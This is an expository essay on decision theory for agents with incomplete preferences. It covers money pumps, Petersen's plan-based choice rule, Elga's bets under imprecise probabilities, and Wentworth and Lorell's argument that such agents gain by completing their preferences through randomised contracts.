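Proposition 6 guarantees less than Proposition 5. It ensures only that the agent carries out a plan that is strongly maximal among the feasible ones, which may be worse than another plan in the tree. This is a limit of sophisticated choice, not of incomplete preferences, since an agent that cares only about money has complete preferences and does just as badly. Petersen therefore concludes only that, in this general setting, the agent's poor results are not due to gaps in its preferences.

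### The four ways of choosing compared

Petersen omits the formal derivations for resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out the plan it liked at the start, so by construction it never follows a plan that was suboptimal from an earlier point of view.

The table lists the results that an agent with transitive preferences and gaps can reach in the two basic trees, depending on how it chooses and whether it applies test (b). The dominated result is A− in the souring tree and A in the sweetening tree.

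| Way of choosing | Souring tree, without test (b) | Souring tree, with test (b) | Sweetening tree, without test (b) | Sweetening tree, with test (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A, B or A− | A or B | A, B or A+ | A, B or A+ |
| Naive | A, B or A− | A or B | B or A+ | B or A+ |
| Sophisticated, with splitting | A or B | A or B | B or A+ | B or A+ |
| Resolute | A or B | A or B | B or A+ | B or A+ |

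A myopic agent can apply test (b) only to options it has already seen. Looking back at these is enough to make it refuse A− on Tuesday, which prevents the loss in the souring tree. To prevent the loss in the sweetening tree, it would have to look ahead, because on Monday it doesn't yet know about the raise. The naive agent already looks ahead, so it needs only test (b) to avoid both losses.

The sophisticated agent's results without test (b) assume that it carries out the solution it picked on Monday.

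### Is this resolute choice under another name?

With test (b), naive, sophisticated and resolute agents can reach the same results in both trees. One might therefore suspect that Petersen's naive and sophisticated agents are resolute, though he doesn't call them that.

Because of test (a), an agent using Petersen's rule never acts against a strict preference, unlike a resolute agent of the counter-preferential kind.

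Petersen's rule differs less from tie-breaking resolute choice. If an agent in the sweetening tree takes B on Monday, intending to get the raise on Tuesday, a resolute agent then accepts A+ because that was the plan. Petersen's rule also lets the agent stay in music, since B was permissible from the start. If an agent in the souring tree takes B on Monday without a plan, a resolute agent may take A− on Tuesday. Petersen's rule still forbids A− because the agent could have kept A, so following the rule requires remembering past options but not past plans.

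An agent can switch plans freely without ending up with a dominated one as long as the tree has no chance nodes. Jaffray showed that when there are chance nodes, an agent that switches freely can combine parts of two undominated plans into a dominated one. To avoid this, it has to keep track of whole plans, much as a resolute agent does.

Gustafsson would probably call all of this resolute choice, as he does Thornley's policy of refusing anything worse than an option already turned down. He has a point, since an agent that applies test (b) violates decision-tree separability whatever we call it. It seems fairest to count Petersen's rule as a form of tie-breaking resoluteness that relies on a record of past options instead of a past intention.

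The rule is also stricter than a useful habit of following plans. It makes A− impermissible on Tuesday, whereas the habit would only lead the agent to decline it. In Broome's example, the rule would even forbid Abraham to turn back, because turning back is worse than never having set out.

The propositions describe what happens to an agent that follows the rule, whether or not rationality requires it to. This is enough to answer Wentworth and Lorell's charge that agents with incomplete preferences follow dominated strategies, since a single workable rule that avoids them is a counterexample. But Gustafsson can accept every proof and still maintain that an agent holding B on Tuesday does nothing irrational if it takes A−.

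## What if the agent does not know which offers will come?

In the decision trees so far, the agent knew on Monday what it could get on Tuesday. Wentworth thinks rules such as the Caprice Rule owe much of their success to this assumption. In his pizza example, a committee that can swap mushrooms for anchovies doesn't yet know whether anyone will later offer it pepperoni for the anchovies. He suspects such rules work mostly because of ways in which small trees differ from the real world.

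Thornley puts the uncertainty into the decision tree. Suppose the agent holds A (accountancy at $60,000) and can exchange it for B (music) on Monday. If it does, there is a 50% chance that the firm will offer it A+ ($61,000) on Tuesday, and the agent would accept that offer with probability p. Exchanging then amounts to a lottery that yields A+ with probability 0.5p and B otherwise.

The plan to keep A was dominated when the raise was certain to be on offer, but it may not be when the offer is uncertain. Even if the agent is sure to accept the raise, the lottery scores 55.5 on the first utility function and 65.5 on the second, while A scores 60 on both. The agent has a preferential gap between them, so it may keep A. An agent that would accept the raise must give up A only when the chance of the offer is at least 10/11.

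One participant in the same online discussion objected that keeping A is still a mistake, because the agent could instead plan to exchange A for B and then accept the raise if it comes. If the offer comes, the agent gets A+, which it prefers to A. If it doesn't, the agent gets B, and it has no preference between A and B. So the plan to exchange never does worse than keeping A and sometimes does better. Whether this is a good reason to prefer the plan depends on how an agent with gaps should compare lotteries.

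### Never worse and sometimes better

A state is one way the uncertain events could turn out. In this example there are two states, one where the firm makes the offer and one where it doesn't. Thornley distinguishes two relations between lotteries.

- X *statewise dominates* Y if the agent likes X's outcome at least as much as Y's in every state, and strictly prefers it in some state.
- X *pseudodominates* Y if, in every state, the agent either likes X's outcome at least as much as Y's or has a gap between them, and it strictly prefers X's outcome in some state.

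Statewise dominance and statewise pseudodominance are the same relation for an agent with complete preferences. Thornley expects advanced agents to prefer one lottery to another when the first statewise dominates the second. The objection to keeping A needs a stronger assumption, because exchanging A pseudodominates keeping it but does not statewise dominate it.

Thornley rejects the stronger principle because it leads to a cycle. In the table, a fair coin determines the outcome of two lotteries, L and M. B+ is a slightly better music career than B and scores one point more on both functions. B− is slightly worse than B and scores one point less on both.

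| Option | Heads | Tails | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | 50 | 70 |
| L | B− | A+ | 55 | 65 |
| A | A | A | 60 | 60 |
| M | A− | B+ | 55 | 65 |

B pseudodominates L, because B is better than B− on heads and there is a gap between B and A+ on tails. L pseudodominates A, because there is a gap between B− and A on heads and A+ is better than A on tails. In the same way, A pseudodominates M, and M pseudodominates B. An agent that always preferred the pseudodominating option would therefore prefer B to L, L to A, A to M, and M to B.

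As the table shows, a single coin toss is enough for all four comparisons. Thornley therefore doesn't need to change the states between comparisons, which the participant who raised the objection suspected him of doing. The utility functions produce no cycle because they leave a gap between each option and the next.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, construct a cycle from just three gambles over three equally likely states.

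| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 pseudodominates G2 because of state 1, G2 pseudodominates G3 because of state 2, and G3 pseudodominates G1 because of state 3. Yet all three gambles give the agent a one-in-three chance of each outcome, so it seems to have no reason to prefer one to another. Francis and Gustafsson hold that cyclic preferences are irrational, and that the best money pumps against them need fewer assumptions than the money pumps against incomplete preferences.

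So the objection to keeping A fails. An agent can reasonably have no preference between A and a gamble on a raise, even though the gamble can't leave it with anything it likes less than A.

### Taking the sugar

Another principle compares options only by the chances of each outcome, not state by state. Francis and Gustafsson give the example of two bets on a fair coin. The first pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the second pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first doesn't statewise dominate the second, because it pays less on tails. But it offers an even chance of $4 or $2 instead of an even chance of $3 or $1, so anyone who likes money should take it.

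On their definition, one gamble *stochastically dominates* another if, for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely as the other to yield something the agent likes at least as much as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to do so.

Read literally, this definition is too strong when preferences have gaps. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of A or B, while a riskier one gives an even chance of unemployment or a dream job that the agent prefers to both A and B. Each gamble has a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, a 50% chance of something at least as good as B, and a 100% chance of something at least as good as unemployment. Only the riskier gamble has any chance of the dream job. The definition therefore implies that the agent must prefer the riskier gamble, however terrible unemployment would be.

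A safer version requires that you can match every chance of an outcome in one gamble with an equal chance of an outcome at least as good in the other, and better in at least one match. The cases below satisfy this version too.

Caspar Hare's 2010 case of "opaque sweetening" sets stochastic dominance against gaps in the agent's preferences. Applied to the career example, a fair coin determines which of two sealed envelopes contains the accountancy offer and which contains the music offer. Someone then adds a small bonus to the left envelope. Taking the left envelope gives the agent an even chance of A+ or B+, and taking the right one gives an even chance of A or B. The left envelope stochastically dominates the right one and scores higher on both utility functions (56 against 55, and 66 against 65).

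But the agent also knows that if it could see inside, it would have no preference. It would see either A+ and B or B+ and A, and it has a preferential gap between the options in each pair. Miriam Schoenfield and others have defended a principle that lets the agent ignore the bonus for this reason. Francis and Gustafsson examine two arguments for the principle.

One argument is that the agent may always defer to its better-informed self, which would not prefer the left envelope. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference can't be right in general. Suppose a coin determines which of two envelopes contains A+ and which contains A. Before looking inside, the agent should be indifferent between them, even though it knows it won't be afterward. A defender of deference would have to explain why the agent may adopt its future lack of preference in the first case but not its future lack of indifference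 in the second.

The other argument is that gambles matter only for the outcomes they lead to, and the left envelope can't contain anything the agent prefers to what is in the right one. Francis and Gustafsson answer that the agent cares about outcomes because of their features, such as pay and fulfilment. The two envelopes offer the same chance of the more fulfilling career, and the left one pays more on average.

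They also describe a choice of pay packages where a preference between gambles makes sense without any preference between outcomes. One option is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. Someone might be unable to compare the fixed package with either result of the toss. But the toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if they value each extra dollar the same as the last, and likewise each extra day, they would presumably prefer the fixed package.

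Francis and Gustafsson then argue directly for taking the left envelope. They call an agent *coin-flip indifferent* between X and Y if it doesn't mind whether it gets X on heads and Y on tails, or the reverse. The argument has four steps.

1. *Coin-flip indifference is transitive.* Suppose it holds between X and Y and between Y and Z, and take a gamble that yields X, Z and Y in three equally likely states. Swapping X with Y, then Y with Z, then X with Y again turns the gamble into Z, X, Y. Each swap leaves one state unchanged, and the sure-thing principle tells the agent to ignore a state where two gambles have the same outcome. So the agent is indifferent at every swap. The gambles at the start and the end differ only in that X and Z have changed places, so the agent is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.
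2. *It holds whenever one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect the agent cares about.* For example, you shouldn't mind whether you get an apple on heads and poison on tails, or the reverse.
3. *It therefore holds across gaps.* An apple and an orange are both better than poison in every respect. You are coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the poison, and between the poison and the orange, so you are coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange.
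4. *The agent must prefer the left envelope.* It wouldn't mind if A and B changed places in the right envelope's gamble. If they did, the left envelope would contain the same career as the right one however the coin landed, plus a bonus.

Critics could say that the second step assumes most of what the argument should prove. Francis and Gustafsson reply that Hare's case raises doubts only about outcomes the agent can't compare, while the second step concerns outcomes it can compare. Rejecting that step would mean giving up reasoning from chances almost entirely. The step is even harder to doubt for the agent in the career example. It knows the probabilities and calculates expected utility on each of its two utility functions, so swapping two equally likely outcomes never changes a gamble's score.

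### Choosing after the coin has landed

If the agent can look inside the envelopes before it chooses, Hare's case becomes a tree with a chance node followed by a choice. The agent chooses between A+ and B after heads, and between A and B+ after tails, so it has four plans.

| Plan | After heads | After tails | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the bonus | A+ | B+ | 56 | 66 |
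| Always choose accountancy | A+ | A | 60.5 | 60.5 |
| Always choose music | B | B+ | 50.5 | 70.5 |
| Never take the bonus | B | A | 55 | 65 |

The agent strictly prefers always taking the bonus to never taking it, so the plan never to take it is dominated. But once the coin has landed, the agent's preferences permit it to decline the bonus, whichever way the coin fell. An agent that tosses a second coin to settle the choice gets each of the four careers with probability 1/4. This lottery scores 55.5 and 65.5, which is also worse than always taking the bonus.

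In some earlier trees, the agent could avoid a loss by refusing anything it liked less than an option it had already given up. This also works in Brian Hedden's holiday puzzle, which Seamus Bradley discusses. On Monday you put $50 into one of two boxes, one holding a ticket for a safari and the other a ticket for a scuba diving trip. On Tuesday you take one box. You can't compare the holidays, even when one comes with $50. If you put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, you get the scuba trip without the $50, when you could have had both by putting the money in the scuba box. Remembering this on Tuesday is enough to rule out the scuba box.

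After heads, the agent with the envelopes also chooses between a sweetened option and an unsweetened one, but it hasn't refused anything. It prefers B+ to B, but could have had B+ only if the coin had landed tails. So a memory of refused offers gives it no reason to turn down B. An agent that always chooses music would also take B, so B isn't a bad choice in itself. Taking B is part of a dominated plan only if the agent would have taken A after tails.

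Dynamic Strong Maximality does exclude the dominated plan before the toss. The plan fails test (a), because the agent prefers another plan that it can still follow.

Under both this plan and the plan of always choosing music, the agent takes B after heads. Petersen's result for naive agents is that a plan is permissible after the toss if and only if it was permissible before. So his rule must permit B as part of the music plan but forbid it as part of the dominated one. It can do this only if test (b) applies to whole plans, including what they would have required after tails. This fits the remark in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the agent "selects plans, not merely prospects".

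However, a naive agent may switch between permissible plans. After heads, it could take B as part of the plan always to choose music. After tails, it could take A as part of the plan always to choose accountancy. An agent disposed to choose in this way never takes the bonus. To rule out this behaviour as well as the plan never to take the bonus, the agent has to settle on one plan before the toss and keep to it, or adopt a standing policy such as always taking the bonus.

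This is a milder failing than ending up with A− when one could have kept A. An agent that takes B after heads hasn't missed an outcome it prefers, because it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The loss appears only across many cases. If a thousand agents never take the bonus, about 500 end up with A and 500 with B, when 500 could have had A+ and 500 B+.

An agent can't make a plan for an offer it hasn't thought of. Bradley reports that Martin Peterson uses this point against planning, since leaving the $50 behind on Tuesday seems just as irrational if you hadn't foreseen that choice on Monday. Bradley doubts that we should demand consistency from agents who don't know what options they will have. But his own view can handle an unforeseen choice, because he holds that making a choice implicitly commits you to choosing consistently later, much as asserting something commits you to its logical consequences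 even if you haven't worked them out. This covers the holiday puzzle, but not an agent that first hears of the envelopes after the toss, because that agent has made no earlier choice.

### Two bets on the rain

So far the agent has known the probabilities, but gaps can also arise when it doesn't. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No exact probability seems right for the next object being toothpaste, and many philosophers would represent your belief by a range, such as 10% to 80%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational agent never has beliefs of this kind.

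His argument uses two bets, which might be about whether it will rain tomorrow.

- *The dry bet*: you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't.
- *The rain bet*: you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't.

The agent decides on the dry bet and then immediately on the rain bet. It cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming, and learns nothing about the weather in between. The table gives the expected gain at each end of the agent's range.

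| Bets accepted | If the chance of rain is 10% | If the chance of rain is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 |
| Dry bet only | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Rain bet only | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Both | $5 | $5 |

Taken alone, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so the agent seems free to refuse it. But if it refuses both, it gets nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed $5. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of the bets. An agent with a precise probability of rain always does, because the dry bet is worth taking when that probability is below 60% and the rain bet when it is above 40%.

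Elga objects to several existing theories because they permit the agent to refuse both bets. Isaac Levi accepted this consequence of his theory. Elga admits that he has no further argument against it, and can only ask the reader to imagine such an agent and agree that something has gone wrong.

Some of the rules on Elga's list judge an option by its lowest expected value across the range. An agent that applied such a rule to each bet separately would refuse both, because the lowest values are −$5 and −$7.50. But such a rule ranks every option, so the agent can do better by predicting its later choice. If it accepted the dry bet, it would add the rain bet, because that replaces a possible expected loss of $5 with a certain gain of $5. If it refused the dry bet, it would refuse the rain bet too and get nothing, so it accepts both. An agent with gaps can't make this prediction, because it may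 accept or refuse the rain bet whatever it did about the dry bet.

Elga considers four ways to make such an agent accept at least one bet.

- *Use the midpoint.* The agent bets as if the chance of rain were 45%, and so accepts both bets. Elga objects that if the evidence is too vague for an exact probability, it should also be too vague for an exact price, such as $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.
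- *Narrow the range.* Refusing the dry bet narrows the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, so it then accepts the rain bet. Elga objects that turning down a bet is not evidence about the weather, just as putting on a raincoat shouldn't make you more confident of rain.
- *Make a plan.* When the agent refuses the dry bet, it also plans to accept the rain bet, and then does so.
- *Judge the sequence.* Each refusal is permissible, but refusing both is irrational. Elga adapts this proposal partly from the rule by Weatherson that gave Thornley's Caprice Rule its name.

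Elga has the same objection to plans and to sequences. Suppose Sally refuses the dry bet and then considers the rain bet. Now suppose instead that she is offered only the rain bet. Her beliefs are the same in both situations, and so is the money at stake, which is all she cares about. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept the rain bet in one situation but not in the other. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is implausible.

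### Replies to Elga

Elga's objection appeals to separability, and defenders of imprecise beliefs can answer it much as defenders of gaps answer Gustafsson. Sally can make a habit of accepting the rain bet whenever she has refused the dry bet. Her preferences allow her to accept it in both situations, so the habit never makes her act against them. If Elga is right about separability, refusing the rain bet would not be irrational, but she can still reliably avoid refusing both bets.

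Looking back at refused offers also works here, unlike in the envelope case. After refusing the dry bet, the agent can see that refusing the rain bet too would leave it with $0, when it could have had a certain $5. Dynamic Strong Maximality would therefore require it to accept the rain bet. However, Petersen's proofs assume precise probabilities, so they don't cover agents with imprecise probabilities in general.

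Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, similarly argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that an agent with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, challenges Elga's claim that his principle of sequential choice favours precise probabilities over every promising imprecise alternative.

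Sarah Moss has developed a view closer to the narrowing proposal. As Bradley explains it, an agent that has to decide identifies with one probability in its range and does what is best according to it. If the agent identifies with 70%, it refuses the dry bet and accepts the rain bet. As long as it keeps identifying with the same probability, it never refuses both.

Bradley objects that this rules out good compromises. Elga's bets can illustrate the point if the agent takes only two probabilities of rain seriously, 10% and 80%. Accepting both bets, which guarantees $5, is then second best at each probability, since the dry bet alone is better at 10% and the rain bet alone is better at 80%. Moss's view would forbid the agent to accept both, but it is hard to see what is wrong with taking a certain $5, especially for someone who doesn't know which probability to trust.

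Bradley separates choosing from picking. When an agent's preferences favour one option, it should choose that option, and its past is irrelevant, as Elga wants. When they favour none, the agent still has to pick something, and some ways of picking are more rational than others. Bradley recommends picking in line with one's earlier choices, because an agent that does so never turns down free money in cases like these. He compares this with a policy of regular exercise, which has benefits even though there may be no strong reason to exercise on any particular Tuesday. His proposal gives up the principle that every maximal option is permissible, but this seems a modest loss, since following the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference.

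### When new evidence changes the range

In Elga's case the agent learns nothing between the bets. An agent that does learn something has to revise its range of probabilities, and how it does so affects whether it can keep to its plans. *The Price of Relearning*, a preprint by Yanç (2026), gives an example that we can put in terms of a business project.

An agent thinks a project has between a 30% and a 70% chance of success. The agent will soon receive a report, which has an 80% chance of being favourable if the project will succeed and a 20% chance if it will fail. The report turns out to be favourable. If the agent updates every probability in its range by Bayes' rule, the new range is about 63% to 90%. The agent might instead update only its best estimate, from 50% to 80%, and then draw a new range around that, say 70% to 90%.

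Investing gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, while staying out gains 0.3 for certain. Yanç's agents judge each option by its lowest expected value. For investing, that value is 0.26 on the updated range, so the agent plans to stay out. On the redrawn range it is 0.4, so the agent invests after all.

Yanç compares three ways for such an agent to choose. It can fix a whole policy at the start, work backwards through the tree using the worst case at each step, or let each later self decide using its own current range. These methods agree for every possible set of payoffs if and only if two conditions hold throughout the tree:

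1. Finding the worst case step by step gives the same values as finding it once for the whole future.
2. The later self's range gives the same worst-case values as the original range does after updating.

An agent with gaps needs less than this to avoid conflict between its plans and its later preferences. Suppose it strictly prefers one option to another only if the first is at least as good on every probability in its range and better on at least one. If it updates each probability by Bayes' rule, the earlier argument for tie-breaking plans still applies. A plan that was maximal at the start remains maximal, whether or not Yanç's first condition holds.

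Redrawing the range removes this protection. On the updated range, investing is worth between 0.26 and 0.81, so the agent has a gap between investing and staying out, and it can stay out as planned. On the redrawn range, investing is worth between 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent strictly prefers it, and a plan that only breaks ties can no longer keep the agent out.

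## Can an agent gain by completing its preferences in advance?

An agent could fill its preferential gaps before any offers arrive, by binding itself to one completion of its preferences, rather than keep the gaps and try to choose well despite them. In *Why Not Subagents*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps have an incentive to do this, because doing so makes them better off even by their original preferences. They offer the argument as a sketch and hope that someone else will make it rigorous.

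In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth once treated a committee with vetoes as a good alternative to a single utility maximiser, but Nate Soares persuaded him that capable committee members would make deals with each other. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares (2023) imagines a market with two traders, Alice and Bob. One possible trade would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, Bob would have as many mushrooms as before and Alice would have two extra peppers, one of which she could give to Bob.

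Soares thinks Alice and Bob can gain by agreeing in advance even if they can't give each other anything. Suppose they expect one of two trades, with equal chances. One gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, and the other gives Bob $1 million and costs Alice $1. If each of them blocks the trade that costs them a dollar, neither gets anything, so they should agree beforehand to accept whichever trade comes.

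### The pizza contract

Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the example. John and David have to share a pizza, and their utilities are as follows.

| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive a few random offers to replace their current pizza, and they accept an offer only if both prefer the new pizza. They would replace mushroom with pepperoni. But John vetoes replacing mushroom with anchovy, and David vetoes replacing anchovy with pepperoni. So as a pair, they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two, just as the agent in the career example has a gap between music and each of two accountancy salaries.

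Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract. John promises not to veto anchovy when they have mushroom, and David promises not to veto pepperoni when they have anchovy. The pair then has complete preferences, ranking sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

David might regret signing if most of the offers favor John. Suppose the pair will hold mushroom with probability 1/4 and anchovy with probability 3/4. They will get one offer, which is anchovy if they hold mushroom and pepperoni if they hold anchovy. The table shows what they can expect.

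| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.75 |

The plain contract in the second row leaves David worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When John and David sign, they draw a random number that decides whether David must give up his veto. If the probability that he must is 1/3, they gain anchovy as often as they lose it, so the probability of anchovy stays at 3/4, and all the probability of mushroom shifts to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so both gain, whatever the exact sizes of their utilities.

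### From one contract to a utility function

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences *strongly incomplete* if the agent prefers some option Y to another option X but has no preference between either of them and a third option Z. In the pizza example, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy. Preferences are *weakly incomplete* if some are missing but no three options fit this pattern.

Some argue that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences can always gain by randomising how it completes its preferences. Let p be the probability that the agent adds a preference for Z over X, and q the probability that it adds a preference for Y over Z. A higher p makes the agent end up with Z more often, and a higher q makes it end up with Z less often.

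1. Set p and q to 1, and compare how often the agent now gets Z with how often it did before.
2. If it gets Z more often, lower p until the frequency is back to its original level. Some value of p must achieve this, because the frequency changes continuously and would be below its original level at p = 0.
3. If it gets Z less often, lower q instead. In the pizza case, setting both to 1 cuts anchovy from 3/4 to 1/4, and lowering q to 1/3 restores it.

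The agent then gets Z as often as before, Y more often and X less often. This may also affect later trades, since an agent that holds Y instead of X may accept different offers. Wentworth and Lorell expect these effects to be improvements too, provided the agent's values already take future trades into account.

The next step is to show that a utility function can represent any preferences that are not strongly incomplete. Two options belong to the same group if the agent has no preference between them. If the agent prefers S to T, and S′ is in the same group as S, then it must have some preference between S′ and T. Otherwise it would have no preference between S′ and either S or T, and its preferences would be strongly incomplete. It can't prefer T to S′, because it would then also prefer S to S′, so it must prefer S′ to T. For any two groups, then, the agent prefers everything in one to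 everything in the other, and numbering the groups from worst to best gives a utility function.

Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only utility maximisers are stable. As long as an agent's preferences are strongly incomplete, some further contract would improve its prospects, so it has a reason to keep signing. They don't say which completion the agent will end up with; they regard that as a bargaining problem.

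The randomised pizza contract shows how little this may require. Two times in three, David keeps his veto. In those cases, the pair prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. These preferences are only weakly incomplete, so the pair counts as a utility maximiser, although it would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as ordinary indifference in an agent that needs a small incentive to trade. But if the menu also had a slightly better pepperoni pizza that David would still veto, the preferences would be strongly incomplete again, and the pair would need another contract.

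A utility function of this kind also ranks only the pizzas. To maximise expected utility, the pair must also choose consistently between lotteries, which the argument doesn't establish. If the pair does maximise expected utility, and is indifferent whenever both members are, then a theorem by Harsanyi implies that its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. For example, John's utility plus twice David's gives 4 points to mushroom and 7 each to anchovy and pepperoni. A pair that maximised this sum would always accept anchovy for mushroom. It could break the tie between anchovy and pepperoni by accepting pepperoni for anchovy one time in three, as happens under the randomised contract.

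### How much of the gain comes from the veto?

Thornley replies that the contract helps because the veto rule makes the agent miss improvements. An agent that follows his Caprice Rule already gives up A in the single-sweetening tree, so it gains nothing from a contract to do so.

The pizza case is harder for him because the gain there depends on randomising. Without randomising, the pair has four plans. Refusing both offers is worth 1.25 to John and 2.5 to David. Accepting only anchovy is worth 1 to John and 3 to David, accepting only pepperoni is worth 2.75 to John and 1.75 to David, and accepting both is worth 2.5 to John and 2.25 to David. Each of these three plans is worse than refusing both for either John or David, so an agent that compares only the four plans may keep refusing both offers.

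Under Thornley's rule, the agent avoids the loss if it also considers plans that use a die. It could plan to accept anchovy for mushroom, and to accept pepperoni for anchovy only if it rolls a one or a two. This plan is worth 1.5 and 2.75, so it dominates refusing both. An agent that already settles its gaps by chance has no obvious reason to ignore such plans. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that the agent in this example should not simply hold on to what it has, but it can do better by following this plan, without completing or otherwise changing its preferences.

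### Looking ahead only when signing

Wentworth and Lorell point out that their own set-up is odd, because John and David ignore later offers when they trade but sign the contract entirely for the sake of later offers. Thornley turns this into a dilemma. An agent that can foresee which trades will be available can plan for them, while one that can't will never notice that it missed A+, so the loss gives it no reason to change. He compares the second agent to someone who doesn't know that a lottery ticket they didn't buy would have won.

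Many agents fall between these two cases. They know roughly how often various offers come, but not which one will come next. Such an agent can see that it will probably miss improvements, so it has a reason to act in advance. But it can also put those probabilities into a decision tree and choose a plan. The worked pizza example fits this description, because John and David don't know whether they will hold mushroom or anchovy.

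One way to remove the oddity is to let John and David look ahead while trading as well. They would then value a pizza partly for what they could exchange it for. If many vegetarians were offering sausage for mushroom, John and David would both want a mushroom pizza, even though neither much likes eating it. Its value to them would fall as trading time ran out, or if they learned there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought.

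A contract based on such values has to change when they do. Even in the simple case, the right probability for David depends on the forecast. If the pair will hold mushroom half of the time instead of a quarter, David has to give up his veto every time to keep the frequency of anchovy constant. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest committing to a policy that responds to new information instead of committing to a fixed set of preferences. This needn't undermine their conclusion, because a pair that maximised the weighted sum above could keep its weights and only change how often it breaks the tie in favour of pepperoni. But following such a policy requires much the same forecasting as the planning it was meant to replace.

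### When no contract helps

Wentworth and Lorell assume that John and David agree about which offers are likely. Suppose instead that John thinks they will hold mushroom half of the time, and David thinks a tenth of the time. John would sign only if David gave up his veto at least half as often as John gave up his own. David would agree to give up his veto at most two ninths as often as John. No pair of probabilities suits them both, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that John and David might still reach a deal by adding bets or insurance.

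This problem doesn't arise for a single agent that has several utility functions but precise probabilities, because the same probabilities apply to every function. It could arise for an agent with a range of probabilities, like the one in Elga's betting example. A contract would then have to be an improvement under every probability in the range as well as every utility function.

The contract also needs both trades to be possible. If nobody ever offers pepperoni for anchovy, John gets nothing in return for accepting anchovy. Wentworth grants that the argument is weaker here. The agent could still add a preference for pepperoni over anchovy, but it would never act on that preference, so it would be indifferent to adding it.

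Some trades are impossible because an outcome can't be undone. One critic of the argument describes three situations. In the first, David is dead and John is in prison; in the second, David is dead and John is free; in the third, John is dead and David is alive. The pair prefers the second to the first, but can't compare either with the third. To gain from a contract as the pizza pair does, they would have to move from the first situation to the third and then to the second, which would require bringing David and then John back to life. They might avoid this problem by trading earlier, while both are alive and the contract can still settle who dies tomorrow. A milder case is a musician who stops practising for several years and may be unable to resume that career, whatever they have decided about their preferences.

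Even when a good contract exists, it may be hard to reach. In the worked case, if John always gives up his veto, both of them gain as long as David gives up his with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. John wants a probability near 2/3 and David wants one near 1/6, so each has an incentive to exaggerate how much they need a better deal. According to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, they can't in general be sure of making every trade that would benefit them both.

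*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* suggests that capable agents would agree on what is fair, for example by settling halfway between each side's best and worst deals. In the pizza case, that means a probability of 5/12, which gives John 1.625 and David about 2.69. Costs of this sort matter a good deal for a market or a real committee, but less for a single agent, because its utility functions are not people who might hide things from each other. But the single agent would still have to pick a probability arbitrarily, since nothing in its preferences favours 5/12 over 1/3 or 1/2.

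Real markets offer a rough test. If traders always completed the market's preferences, a single utility function could describe the market, and economists would say it had a representative agent. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists think most real markets don't have one. They infer that, if this is right, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts and taking a share of the gains. It seems at least as likely that many of these contracts would cost more to arrange than they are worth.

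### Two money pumps with equal chances

Thornley also argues that committing in advance may not help even an agent that judges each offer in isolation. Suppose the designer of such an agent expects it to face one of two decision trees, each with probability 1/2. In both, the agent first chooses between A and B.

- The *A+ pump* is the single-sweetening tree, where choosing A is dominated.
- In the *B+ pump*, an agent that chooses A can later exchange it for B+. Choosing B is therefore dominated.

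If the agent chooses A with probability p, its chance of a dominated result is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The designer can't reduce this chance by making the agent always choose A or always choose B. If the A+ pump had a probability of 0.6, always choosing B would reduce the chance of a dominated result to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead. An agent that always chose B would also never get A or B+, so the designer would not just be replacing worse results with better ones.

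Thornley's calculation is correct, but other things matter besides the chance of a dominated result. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at every gap, including the later choice between B and A+ or between A and B+. The designer could instead make it prefer A+ to B and B to A. The table compares these two agents with a third that looks ahead and plans to take the bonus in either tree. The comparison uses the utility functions from the career example, where B+ scores 51 and 71.

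| Agent | Results | Chance of a dominated result | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
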